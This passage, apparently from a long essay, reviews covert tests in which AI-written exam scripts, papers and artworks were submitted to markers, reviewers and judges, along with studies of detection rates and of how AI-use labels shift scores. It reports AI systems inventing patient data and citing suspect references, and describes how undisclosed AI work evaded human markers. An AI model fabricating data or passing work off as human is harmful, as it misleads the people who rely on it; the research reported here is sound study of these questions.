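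This experiment would be difficult because it would have to be large. With the invented figures above, an experimenter would need about 470 submissions to have an 80% chance of detecting that field A discriminates better. At two reviews each, those submissions would take 1,900 to 3,800 hours of reviewers' time, and a small field may not have enough journals.

Planting one clear error and counting how many reviewers mention it, as Nihar Shah did, would take much less work. The error could be a table that contradicts the text, which reviewers in sociology and chemistry should find about equally easy to spot. If 10% of reviewers in one field noticed it and 35% in the other, about 43 reviewers from each field would be enough for the same 80% chance of detecting the difference. Their reviews would take 170 to 340 hours in total. A few more reviewers should get the correct version, to check that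 those who complain about the table aren't complaining about everything. The experimenter should also say beforehand how small a difference between the fields would disprove the accusation, which none of the journal hoaxers did.

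## What secret exam scripts showed about markers

Unlike journal hoaxers, a university that wants to test its own markers can give permission itself, pay for the extra marking and mix the fake scripts with hundreds of real ones. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, describe such a test at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023. They submitted answers written by GPT-4 to the online exams for five undergraduate psychology modules. Markers raised no concerns about 94% of these scripts.

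### How the Reading test worked

The university's IT staff created accounts for 33 invented students, which were used to submit 63 scripts alongside 1,134 real ones. In three modules, students had two and a half hours to write four answers of up to 200 words each. In the other two, they had eight hours to write a 1,500-word essay. Students took the exams at home with access to notes and the internet, but the rules banned AI.

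The researchers gave GPT-4 each question with a short standard prompt asking for references to academic literature. They deleted any reference list it added and formatted the essays' headings, but otherwise left the text unchanged. They also submitted every answer it produced, whereas The AI Scientist's developers improved their results by choosing the best drafts.

Academic staff and trained PhD students marked the scripts anonymously. The marking system had no built-in detection software, but the department had told markers to look out for answers that seemed too good to be true, covered material nobody had taught, or cited references that didn't fit the argument. The markers didn't know about the test, but they knew students might be using AI. ChatGPT was in the news daily, and colleagues were talking about it.

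Markers flagged four of the 63 AI scripts (6%) for suspected misconduct, and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. With so few scripts, the exact 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 2% to 15%. Adams (2024) reported in the Guardian article *AI Turing Test* that markers had flagged one of 33 entries, which doesn't match the paper's count.

| Module | AI scripts | Flagged | AI's median grade | Chance of beating a random group of students |
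|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, short answers | 16 | 1 | Higher than students' | Nearly 100% |
| First year, short answers | 16 | 2 | Higher by almost a full degree class | Nearly 100% |
| Second year, short answers | 14 | 1 | Higher | Nearly 100% |
| Second year, essay | 14 | 0 | Higher | Nearly 100% |
| Final year, essay | 3 | 0 | Lower | 19% |

On average the AI scripts scored just over half a degree class higher than the students' scripts, or a little more than five marks out of 100. The final-year result is the exception, but it comes from only three scripts.

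To get the last column, the researchers randomly drew as many student scripts as there were AI scripts in that module, checked whether the AI scripts had the higher median grade, and repeated this 100,000 times. Scarfe and colleagues' headline figure of 83.4% appears to be the simple average of the five modules, since four results of 99.5% and one of 19% would give exactly that. The final-year module therefore counts as much as a module with 16 AI scripts. Weighting the modules by their number of AI scripts would give about 96%.

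Both numbers describe comparisons between groups of scripts, not the chance that one AI script beats one student's. Luck in individual grades mostly averages out across a group, so a group with even a modest advantage can score higher in nearly every comparison. More usefully, only 16% of student scripts scored above the AI's median for their module.

### Who knew

This was an organiser-approved blind test. The pro vice-chancellor for education, the deans for teaching and learning, the co-chairs of a teaching subcommittee and the head of the psychology school all approved it. A few other people knew because they set up the accounts or arranged the extra marking. The university paid for that marking, so the complaint about unpaid labour that reviewers made against Intology and Autoscience does not apply here.

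Nobody asked the markers for consent. The head of the university's ethics committee read the full plan and decided it was a quality assurance exercise, which did not need an ethics application. That label is reasonable for a university checking its own exams, but less convincing for a published study that drew lessons for the whole education sector. Because of that decision, the committee never weighed the deception as it would have for research on people.

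After analysing the results, the researchers invited all the markers to two sessions, where they explained the test and asked for feedback. None of the markers had known about it. Scarfe and colleagues describe them as very supportive, but the head of school chaired both sessions, so anyone who was annoyed may have kept quiet. Still, the markers heard about the test directly and could ask questions.

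### The number that is missing

The study doesn't report how many of the 1,134 genuine scripts the markers flagged. If they flagged 6% of those too, about 72 scripts, they couldn't tell AI scripts from real ones. If they flagged 1%, or about 11, an AI script was roughly six times as likely as a genuine one to raise suspicion, so the markers had some ability to recognise AI scripts even though they missed most of them. The study has a control group, unlike most journal hoaxes, but uses it only to compare grades.

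The university presumably has this number, because markers reported their concerns through its normal misconduct procedure. It would be hard to interpret, though, because a flag on a "genuine" script might be correct. Students could have used AI at home, and Scarfe and colleagues think it very likely that some did and that the markers missed it. *Generative AI tools in reflective essays* describes one class in which detection software suggested that a fifth of the students had used AI despite several written warnings.

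People who test detection software have the same difficulty. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, flagged 14.9% and 8.9% of supposedly human texts from 2023 to 2025. It doesn't count these flags as confirmed errors, because the writers might have had help from AI.

The 6% also includes only the scripts that markers reported, and they may have noticed more. *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence* suggests that academics may be reluctant to flag suspicious work because they can't easily verify that AI wrote it. The Reading test is therefore good evidence that students could get away with using AI, but weaker evidence that markers couldn't recognise it.

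### Hits and false alarms

In several other studies, markers were told that some work might be AI-made. The table gives the share of AI work they identified (hits) and the share of human work they wrongly called AI (false alarms).

| Work | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Programming assignments | 69% | 22% |
| Medical students' reflections on clinical placements | 57% | 21% |
| Medical students' essay answers | 45% | 44% |

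The programming figures come from *Student Mastery or AI Deception?* (2023), in which instructors and teaching assistants judged 32 solutions. Individual accuracy varied widely, and at least one person got everything right. In the essay study, *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance on Medical School Essay-Style Concept Appraisal*, the assessors identified 9 of 20 AI answers but misjudged 21 of 48 student answers, so they were effectively guessing.

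In *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?*, Wraith, Carnegy and colleagues (2025) gave each of 28 educators at Imperial College London four reflections and asked them to think aloud while deciding who had written each one. Across all four topics, the educators correctly identified AI's work in 32 of 56 judgements and mistook students' work for AI's in 12 of 56. They often took spelling mistakes as a sign of a student and polished prose as a sign of AI, so students who write well risk being mistaken for AI.

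These educators did better than chance, but their error rates would be far too high for a real exam. If Reading's markers had performed at the same level, they would have caught 36 of the 63 AI scripts and wrongly flagged about 240 genuine ones. Only about one flag in eight would have been right, so the Reading markers' reluctance to flag anything looks fairly sensible. The Imperial educators could also guess freely, since their answers wouldn't lead to a misconduct hearing for anyone.

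Training doesn't necessarily solve this. In an experiment described in The Open University's *Developing robust assessment in the light of Generative AI developments*, 43 markers each marked batches of five student scripts and three AI scripts before and after a short course on spotting AI. The course considerably improved their detection of AI scripts but also greatly increased false alarms. Markers said they had started to see signs of AI everywhere. NCFE's *Our Assessment Innovation Fund pilot with The Open University* adds that the same signs appeared in genuine answers, particularly those of weaker students. The course may mostly have made markers more willing to say "AI", which would raise both rates without making them better at telling AI scripts from student ones.

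In *Detection of GPT-4 Generated Text in Higher Education*, Perkins, Roe and colleagues (2023) came closer to real exam conditions. At a private university in Southeast Asia, they mixed 22 AI scripts with 963 genuine ones and told the 15 markers they were doing so. They had considered not telling them but decided that markers should be able to refuse the extra work. The markers reported 12 of the 22 AI scripts, a far higher rate than at Reading.

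Much of that success may have been due to software. The markers could see a score from Turnitin, a widely used plagiarism checker that had just added AI detection. They reported eight of the ten AI scripts that Turnitin scored at 75% or more, but only four of the 12 with lower scores. In two of those four cases, the markers had recognised the test account. The markers also reported some genuine students, but Perkins and colleagues withheld the number because misconduct cases are confidential. A total wouldn't have identified anybody, and without it readers can't judge how many students may have been wrongly reported alongside the 12 AI scripts.

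The cleanest comparison comes from the Durham University study *Evaluating AI and human authorship quality in academic writing through physics essays* (Yeadon, Agra and colleagues, 2024). Its student essays were written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so hardly any can have contained AI text. Five experienced markers graded 60 sets of essays, half of them by GPT-4, before judging who had written each set. They gave the two groups similar grades and did only slightly better than chance at telling them apart. In a 2026 study covered by the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 60 trainee teachers judged whether school-style essays were written by a human or AI, and were right 49.9% of the time.

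### Newer models

The Reading test is now out of date as a measure of what AI can do. Scarfe and colleagues thought the poor final-year grades might reflect GPT-4's trouble with abstract reasoning, though they warned against reading much into three scripts. A similar test at ETH Zurich shows how quickly that kind of weakness can disappear.

For *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025), Ding, Soldà and colleagues secretly submitted AI answers to two take-home exams in a third-year algorithms course. Students had two weeks to write original proofs for each exam. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, narrowly failed both, with 46% and 56% against pass marks of 50% and 60%. OpenAI's o1-preview, released four months later, passed both with 62% and 92%. In the second exam it did better than 58% of the students, some of whom may have used AI.

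The researchers had the models attempt each exercise three times and submitted the best attempt, so these grades are somewhat higher than a student would get by copying the first answer. They told the graders afterwards and asked permission to use the results, and everyone agreed. One grader had been suspicious. The others said they couldn't distinguish the AI's answers from students' even after learning which were the AI's.

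That is weaker evidence about the graders than it sounds. Ding and colleagues had found the unedited answers easy to recognise, so they removed repeated questions, excess headings and other giveaways before submitting them. They also give no false-alarm rate. The graders did notice that the AI's confident but wrong arguments took much longer to disprove than a correct proof did to check.

### What universities changed

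The University of Reading's announcement of the results, *AI generated exam answers go undetected in real world blind test*, presented the university as an example to others because it was forming new policies and guidance. Rowsell's *AI exam answers undetected and outperform students at UK campus* quoted Elizabeth McCrum, the university's pro vice-chancellor for education, as favouring a move from "outmoded ideas of assessment" to tasks closer to the skills that students will need at work, including using AI.

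The Open University's *Generative AI and Assessment toolkit v2* (2026) similarly tells staff to assume that students have powerful AI and that no assessment is AI-proof. It recommends setting tasks that make students show their reasoning and judgement, instead of trying to prevent or detect AI use.

There is some doubt about how well redesigning tasks works. In the Open University's marker experiment, AI answers passed on 58 of 59 questions, including the workplace-style tasks that the researchers considered most robust. In *The impact of generative AI on academic integrity of authentic assessments*, Kofinas, Tsay and Pike (2025) found that more realistic tasks did not help markers at two other British universities detect AI. Redesigned tasks may teach students more useful things, but they don't show who did the work.

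Supervision is a more direct answer. Ding and colleagues recommend giving take-home exams less weight and adding in-class assessments. SQA (2026) reports that since 2024–25, pupils in Scottish schools have had to write a first draft of their writing portfolios under supervision, which also gives teachers something to compare with the final version. But supervised exams are expensive and can't easily replace a dissertation. *The perfect storm*, from QAA, Britain's university quality agency, concludes that a single sector-wide approach would be difficult to implement.

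Universities could also rely more on software, which has improved faster than human markers have. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) reports error rates near zero for Pangram, though some open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text. Detection is harder when students mix their own writing with AI's. Luckhurst's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* reports that a 2026 study found Turnitin's scores unreliable on such papers. Turnitin replied that its scores did rise with the amount of AI text and that it accepts missing some AI text to avoid false accusations.

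### What would settle whether markers can tell

A decisive test needs scripts whose origin is certain. Essays from before ChatGPT meet that condition, and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) uses them to measure how often detectors wrongly flag human writing. But those essays are getting old, and students who read a lot of AI text may now write more like it. It would be better to have current students type their answers under supervision, without AI, and have current models answer the same questions. Some scripts should mix human and AI writing, since students who cheat will often edit what the AI wrote.

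Markers should grade all the scripts first, then rate how likely each one is to be AI-made and say separately whether they would report it. This would separate markers' ability to recognise AI from their willingness to report it. The university could get their consent in advance, as conferences could with reviewers, and then run the test during normal marking so that a report feels like a real accusation. No student would face an investigation, because the organisers would know who had written each test script.

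The test would have to be much larger than Reading's. If markers report 6% of AI scripts and 2% of human ones, a university would need about 380 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if the same few people mark them all. The university should publish both rates for each type of exam and name the AI model, because the results may change with the next model.

If markers' ratings separate AI scripts from student scripts well but markers report almost nothing, the university can help by making it easier to raise a doubt without accusing anyone, such as by asking the student to explain the answer in person. If the ratings are no better than chance, telling markers to be more vigilant will only produce more false accusations.

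## Whether telling the judges would change the result

Reading's markers did not know that GPT-4 had written some of the scripts. They might have given the same grades if they had known which ones, in which case the comparison of grades did not need secrecy. A test of an AI's ability needs secrecy only if judges score the same work differently when they know a machine made it. A test of whether judges notice AI work always needs some secrecy, because telling them which entry is AI-made gives away the answer.

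Researchers have tested the effect of disclosure by showing people identical work under different labels. In most of these experiments, an AI label lowers scores a little, but the effect depends on the kind of work and how much of it the AI did.

### AI-use statements in research papers

The most direct experiment on research papers used AI reviewers instead of people. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and replaced only the text of each paper's section on AI use. The new statements ranged from no AI use to AI having done everything. Between these were statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research, or that an AI agent had run the experiments and drafted the paper while the authors reviewed each step. Six AI models rated the papers from 0 to 10, producing 23,652 reviews.

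Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to any model's ratings. The average changes ranged from −0.07 to +0.13 points compared with a statement of no AI use. The table shows the changes when the AI did more. Five of the models rated papers both by giving scores alone and by writing a review first. The sixth, Jev, can't write reviews because it produces probabilities instead of text.

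| AI reviewer | AI agent, scores alone | AI agent, after a review | AI did everything, scores alone | AI did everything, after a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | −0.11 | – | −2.42 | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −0.03 | −4.12 | −0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.42 | −0.47 |
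| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.32 | −0.52 | −0.43 |

Every model significantly penalised papers supposedly written by AI alone, but only Jev, Sonnet and Argon significantly penalised those attributed to the AI agent.

A few tenths of a point can decide whether a paper is accepted. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers based on one AI reviewer's rating. Three of the reviewer models gave lower ratings to papers that disclosed an AI agent. With those models, an accepted paper was 8 to 18 percentage points more likely to lose its place if it disclosed an agent than if the same model reviewed it again without the disclosure.

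Of the experiment's statements of AI use, the one saying that AI did everything is closest to what a covert demonstrator hides. But it is also the only one in which the authors don't take responsibility for the content, which may partly explain the models' responses. A demonstrator could honestly write that AI did the work and that named people had checked it and would answer for it, and this might be penalized less.

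These results may not apply to people. Leysen and colleagues know of no study that tests whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating, so evidence about human judges has to come from other kinds of work.

### The same text under different labels

Most of that evidence concerns creative writing. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people between March 2023 and June 2024, telling some readers that AI had written a text and others that a person had written it. The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. At that rate, a story that would have scored 5 out of 7 gets about 4.7. Dolan (2026) reports in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that the penalty persisted when readers judged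 coherence and logic, and when the researchers described the AI as a human writer's tool.

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable penalty for labelling a story as AI-written. The researchers gave 254 readers one of two very short stories, both by Claude, with an AI author, a human author or no author named. The average ratings were 4.52 with the AI label, 4.72 with the human label and 4.37 with no label. Stories with the AI label scored about 4% lower than those with the human label, which is compatible with Raj's result, but the study was too small to distinguish an effect that small from none. Judges in a blind contest see no author, so the unlabelled stories are the closer comparison, and the AI-labelled stories scored slightly higher than those.

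Even a modest penalty for known AI authorship can change who wins a contest. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a given style, such as Cockney. One passage came from a translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and the other from GPT-4. Without labels, people chose the AI's passage 55.3% of the time. With correct labels, they chose it 47.8% of the time, so it lost its small majority. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the AI's passage carried the human label, the figure rose to 61.5%. Some of the labels' effect may reflect Queneau's fame, since the human label named him and the researchers tried plainer labels only on AI judges.

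Thirteen AI models that did the same task reacted more strongly, choosing the AI's passage 49.4% of the time without labels and 29.8% with correct ones. If AI models also react more strongly than people when they review papers, Leysen and colleagues' figures overstate the penalty that human reviewers would impose.

Studies of factual and technical work have had mixed results. In *Penalizing Transparency?* (2025), Cheong, Guo and colleagues had 1,970 people rate the same news article, and a line disclosing AI help lowered its ratings slightly. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), an experiment on computer code, found that disclosing AI use had no measurable effect on reviewers' ratings. The experiment was large enough to detect the penalty an earlier study had found, but some reviewers may have missed the label, since only 28 of the 238 written comments on AI-labelled code mentioned AI.

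### What a general warning does

Judges who know that some entries are AI-made, but not which, may try to guess. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an older experiment in which people read Airbnb profiles with human or AI labels. The AI label lowered their trust only when they believed they were seeing a mixture of both. The AI Scientist's reviewers, who had been warned about AI submissions, were in a similar position.

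Editors of the medical journal *Stroke* were in that position too when it ran an essay contest in 2024 with 22 essays by humans and 12 by AI. Silva, Khera and colleagues report in *Reviewer Experience Detecting and Judging Human Versus Artificial Intelligence Content* that 38 members of the editorial board rated the essays and guessed who had written them. They rated the human and AI essays similarly and guessed correctly half the time, but they were less likely to name an essay the best on its topic if they thought AI had written it. When judges guess this poorly, and raise false alarms as often as the exam markers did, a human writer can easily lose a prize because the judges wrongly suspect AI.

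Uncertainty about AI use may hurt human work more than AI work. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) paid 69 people with machine-learning experience to rate research abstracts. The researchers told about half the raters how much AI had contributed to each abstract and left the rest to guess. On a scale from −2 to +2, estimated trust in the human-written abstracts was 0.78 among informed raters and 0.38 among those guessing. For the wholly AI-written abstracts, it was 0.54 and 0.51. The sample was small, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a conference that warns its reviewers about AI submissions should check whether the warning lowers everyone's scores.

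### Why the organisers can still know

If a label lowers scores, someone who submits AI work to test the AI's ability has a good reason not to tell the judges which entry is AI-made, but no reason to hide it from organisers who don't score the entries. Leysen and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for ordinary papers, in which conferences could require an AI-use statement but not show it to an AI reviewer.

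The penalty also strengthens the complaint against secrecy. If judges score a story lower when they learn that AI wrote it, the demonstrator has withheld information they would have used. In a contest that rewards human skill, they would be right to use it. Todasco and Cesare's readers guessed that a story had taken about two and a half hours to write with a human label, and about six minutes with an AI label. If the prize is partly for the work behind a story, a judge who admires the supposed human writer more isn't misjudging the text. Secrecy therefore helps the demonstrator most in the contests where judges have most reason to object to it.

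Research conferences are different because they mainly judge whether the findings are sound and important. Leysen and colleagues argue that lowering a score for the disclosure alone is a bias, since the paper is otherwise identical. One could object that reviewers can't check most experiments and that some AI research systems have invented data, so extra doubt is reasonable. Leysen and colleagues reply that doubt should lead a reviewer to examine the evidence, code and data. That is a good answer if the reviewer has the code and the time to read it, but many volunteer reviewers don't.

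### Alternatives without deception

Demonstrators can avoid deceiving anyone, but each way of doing so leaves some questions unanswered.

| Method | What it can measure | What it can't measure |
|---|---|---|
| Conference for AI-made papers | Which AI papers are best, and what the AI did | How they compare with human papers |
| Mock review | How experts judge a paper when they know it is a study | How carefully they would read a real submission |
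| Paid evaluators | The quality of AI and human work side by side | Whether ordinary volunteers would notice faults |
| AI category in a contest | Which AI entry the judges prefer | Whether it would beat the human entries |

The largest open test so far was Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025 that required every paper to have an AI system as its main author. Its organisers report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) that they received 253 complete papers, which three AI models reviewed. Human experts then read the 79 highest-scoring papers, and the organisers accepted 48.

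Authors had to report how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages, from forming a hypothesis to writing the manuscript. Covert demonstrators have often given much less detail. Papers in which AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but 14.9% of acceptances. By those figures, about 12% of them were accepted, compared with 21% of the rest.

Bianchi and colleagues think this suggests that human involvement improved the papers. But if the AI reviewers could see how much the AI had done, they may instead have penalised papers that AI wrote alone, as Leysen and colleagues' reviewers did. The AI reviewers were also inconsistent. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23. Gemini's scores differed from the human experts' by an average of 2.73 points.

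The organisers published every submission and review, so failures are as visible as successes. They also ran an automatic check of the references, and only about 44% of the papers had no suspect ones. Developers still entered. *The Denario project* (2025) reports that the conference accepted a paper generated entirely by its system, and *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes submitting work to get feedback from the AI reviewers. Developers can therefore demonstrate a system by entering openly, although acceptance at a conference for AI authors is less impressive than acceptance at ACL.

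A mock review is better suited to work that would be dangerous to publish. In Öztürk, Karahan and colleagues (2025), *Artificial intelligence as author*, GPT-4o invented data on about 1,000 people with cardiac arrest and wrote a study of them. If the team had secretly sent it to a medical journal, the journal might have published results from patients who never existed. Instead, 14 experienced reviewers agreed to assess it, knowing it might be AI-made.

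Six of the 14 reviewers recommended rejection, four wanted major revisions and four would have accepted the paper after minor ones. Eleven did not recognise it as AI-made, despite the warning. The study included no human-written paper, so it can't show whether the reviewers would have suspected one just as rarely. Öztürk and colleagues also point out that the reviewers may have taken the task less seriously than a real submission, or read more carefully because they knew it was a study. The team decided it didn't need an ethics board's approval because it used no real patient data, but that overlooks the reviewers, whose judgement it was studying.

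For a mock review in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people edit human-written and AI-written abstracts, then asked recruited reviewers which they would accept. When the people editing knew the source, the reviewers accepted 73.6% of the abstracts originally written by humans and 77.3% of those originally written by AI, which is not a significant difference.

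Paying evaluators makes such comparisons easier and answers the complaint about free labour. Akpinar's team found most of its readers through a company that supplies annotators, and required them to have recently submitted or reviewed a machine-learning paper. A start-up could hire similar people without involving a conference. Paid evaluators can also see human and AI versions of the same work, which reviewers of a normal submission never do. But spending an hour on a few abstracts is much easier than reviewing a whole paper. A demonstrator who pays the evaluators should also let someone else choose them.

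A contest can instead put AI work in its own category, as Boris Eldagsen wanted for photography. Human entrants then don't lose places to AI work. If the same judges score both categories on one scale, the organisers can roughly compare AI and human work, but the AI scores will reflect any marks the judges took off because of the label.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Some work can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion of it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He developed it with Claude, the company's AI, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

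The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for accepting it:

- Experts had already vetted the way the library states the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
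- Several separately written proof checkers accepted the result.

Anyone with enough computing power can repeat these checks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker checked the full proof in less than 28 minutes.

Alpöge had no reason to hide Claude's part, because none of the checks depends on it. The community's statement doesn't even mention Claude.

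The checks show that the proof is correct, but not how much of it Claude found. Readers need Alpöge's account or the records of the work to know that. People also have to explain the proof, and Radar Digital reported on 25 November that there was still no complete explanation for human readers. Nobody needed to judge whether the result was important, because mathematicians had wanted a proof for more than 150 years. When an AI-made paper answers a question the AI chose, someone still has to judge whether the result is important, even if a computer can confirm every line.

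Similarly, anyone can run a computer program against a set of tests or time it against a rival, though tests can miss faults that a proof would rule out. Scientists can compare a prediction with later measurements. Outsiders can partly check a machine-learning paper by rerunning the code to see whether they get the same numbers, but other researchers still have to judge whether the experiment was well designed and worth doing.

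Fiction allows no such check. Software can find copied passages, but only readers can decide whether a story is good, and their answers depend partly on who they think wrote it. In photography, a camera's original file can help to show that an image is a photograph, as Nikon's critics wanted it to, but not that the photograph deserves a prize. An AI image's origin also disqualifies it from a photography contest, however good it looks, so a demonstrator who hides that origin is withholding something the judges are supposed to consider.

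### Three reviewers for each paper

Most label experiments use texts from one source and change only the label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* points out that this can measure the effect of the label but not of who made the work. To find out whether secrecy is necessary in peer review, a conference would need to vary both the label and the source.

An experiment could mix AI-made papers with ordinary human submissions and send each one to three reviewers. The first would get no warning, the second would be told that some papers were AI-made, and the third would see a truthful label on the paper. The reviewers would consent in advance and submit their scores before reading one another's reviews. The organisers would withdraw the AI-made papers before making any decisions.

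If the penalty is 0.31 standard deviations, the size the earlier study of code review found, the conference would need about 165 AI-made papers for an 80% chance of detecting it. It would need somewhat fewer if reviewers of the same paper tend to agree. The 495 reviews for 165 papers would take 990 to 1,980 hours. That is a lot of work, but less than NeurIPS took on for its 2021 experiment.

If the three groups of reviewers gave AI-made papers about the same scores, someone testing an AI's ability could label its papers without affecting their scores. If only the labelled papers scored lower, a general warning like ICBINB's would be enough. If the warning lowered scores too, there would be a real case for telling reviewers only after they had scored the papers, provided the organisers knew. Comparing the human papers' scores across the groups would show whether the warning had made reviewers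 harsher on AI work alone or on all papers.

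## What contests, conferences and journals did afterwards

People who fool an institution often expect the embarrassment to make it change. One contest clearly changed its rules because an AI image had won a prize, and a second probably did. Conferences and journals, however, made most of their new rules because many ordinary authors and reviewers were using AI without saying so.

### Eldagsen and the Sony awards

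When Boris Eldagsen refused his Sony World Photography Award in April 2023, he said he had applied "as a cheeky monkey" to find out whether contests were prepared for AI images. The World Photography Organisation, which runs the awards, then accused him of deliberately misleading it. Both sides agree that he told the organisers about the AI before they announced the winners, but disagree about how much he told them.

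Eldagsen (2023), in *Sony World Photography Awards 2023*, gives a chronology based on his emails.

| Date | What happened, by Eldagsen's account |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | He enters *The Electrician* without saying how he made it, because the rules allow "any device" |
| 13 January 2023 | The organisers shortlist it and ask for a larger file, its date and where it has appeared |
| 2 March | They tell him he has won |
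| 3 March | He writes that his work has shifted towards AI generators, explains the image's background and proposes a panel discussion |
| 7 March | They reply that he can keep the award |
| 14 March | They announce the winners. Their press officer asks him about the image, and he sends a statement calling his images "synthetically produced" |
| 21 March | He asks again for a public discussion and accepts an offer of a written interview on their blog, but the questions never arrive |
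| 13 April | He refuses the award on stage in London |
| 14 April | The image disappears from the organisers' website and exhibition |

The organisers of the Sony World Photography Awards said the photographer had confirmed the "co-creation" of the image with AI before the announcement, and pointed out that entrants give warranties about their work, according to The Independent's *Photographer refuses award at top photography prize*. They also said the creative category welcomed experimental methods. Australian Photography's *Artist refuses prize for AI creation at Sony World Photo Awards* reports this defence and their later claim that his warranties were invalid. By then they had suspended their activities with him, according to DW's *Photography award winner admits image was AI-generated* (2023). Silicon Republic's *Artist refuses photography award after revealing photo was made by AI*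 reports that a spokesperson said he had misled them about the extent of the AI's role.

In his 14 March statement, Eldagsen said plainly that his images are not photographs, though he also used the word "co-creation", which someone could take to mean that he had used AI to alter a photograph. What the organisers knew before that day depends on his email of 3 March, which he published with gaps. In an interview for Falmouth University's *Boris Eldagsen on AI generated images* (2023), he said that he learned of his selection in mid-February, immediately explained how he had made the image and told the organisers they could disqualify him. The chronology quotes dated emails, so its March date is more reliable than his memory a few months later.

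The judges therefore chose the image without knowing about the AI, but the organisers had at least some warning 11 days before they announced the winners and 41 days before the ceremony. If the category accepted AI images, the AI's role was no reason to call Eldagsen's warranties invalid, and if it didn't, the organisers could have withdrawn the award in March. Eldagsen's best evidence that the contest was unprepared is how its staff handled his disclosure, but they would have faced the same problem if he had disclosed the AI when he entered.

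The rules are now much clearer. The World Photography Organisation's *Open competition* rules for the 2025 awards require every entry to start from a photograph. They state that "Computer generated content cannot be the origin of the Entry". Entrants must describe any manipulation, and the organisers may ask for the original file. The organisation's *Student competition* rules for 2027 have the same clause.

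Digital Camera World's *The next generation of photographers shortlisted* treats the ban on images with computer-generated origins as new since Eldagsen's refusal, but doesn't quote the earlier rules. According to The Phoblographer, the 2023 contest already required entrants to have taken their images in 2022, and one could argue that nobody "takes" an AI image. The new clause still removes the ambiguity that Eldagsen relied on, though it doesn't create the separate competition for AI images that he wanted.

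World Press Photo, a photojournalism contest, adopted a similar ban in 2023, though no one had fooled it. It had planned to allow generative AI in one category if a photograph remained "the source and central part of the work". Photojournalists protested, and the contest quickly excluded AI-generated images, according to Domus' *World’s top photojournalism prize says no to AI-improved pictures* (2023). The photojournalists objected because they thought AI images had no place in a contest about real events. They could have thought so without Eldagsen, though his refusal seven months earlier may have made them more alert to the issue.

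### Allen and the Colorado State Fair

The clearest reform followed a win that may not have been secret. In August 2022 Jason Allen, a game designer, won $300 and first place for emerging digital artists at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. He had worked on it for about 80 hours, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With Artificial Intelligence Wins at State Fair*. AI Business' *Art Generated by AI Wins First Prize at Colorado State Fair* reports that he generated the picture with Midjourney, enlarged it with another program and refined at least 10% of it in Photoshop.

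Allen wrote online that he had "set out to make a statement using Midjourney in a competitive manner", which sounds as if he entered to demonstrate something. But he also says he told fair officials he used Midjourney, while the judges say they found out only afterwards. Both accounts could be true, since the officials may not have told the judges, or the name may have meant little to them in 2022. "I won, and I didn't break any rules," he told Roose (2022), in *AI-Generated Art Won a Prize. Artists Aren’t Happy*. He was right, because the fair had no rule about disclosing AI.

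Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With A.I. Won a State Fair Last Year* (2023) reports that the controversy over Jason Allen's 2022 win led the Colorado State Fair to require artists to disclose any use of an AI image generator. Allen called this a "discriminatory mark" against AI art. He entered again in 2023 and didn't place in the top three. Artists had used AI for 19 of that year's 55 digital arts entries, and one of the 19 won third prize in the professional division. Officials said they might later create a separate AI category.

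There is strong evidence that Allen's win caused this rule. The fair had no such rule before, it acted in time for its next contest, and the rule requires exactly the information the judges said they had lacked. The local television station KOAA gave the same explanation in *Controversial AI-created artwork that won first place, sparks changes*.

The reform is modest, though, because it depends on artists telling the truth, and none of these reports mentions a way to check their declarations. Someone could probably still fool the judges, but would now be breaking a rule.

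The affair also did little obvious harm to the fair. In its 2023 call for entries, printed by Kiowa County Press (2023), the fair recalled that the previous year's contest "went viral" and started a global conversation about AI. Organisers who fear embarrassment may be overestimating the harm, at least when the entrant broke no rule and is not accused of hiding anything.

### Astray's flamingo

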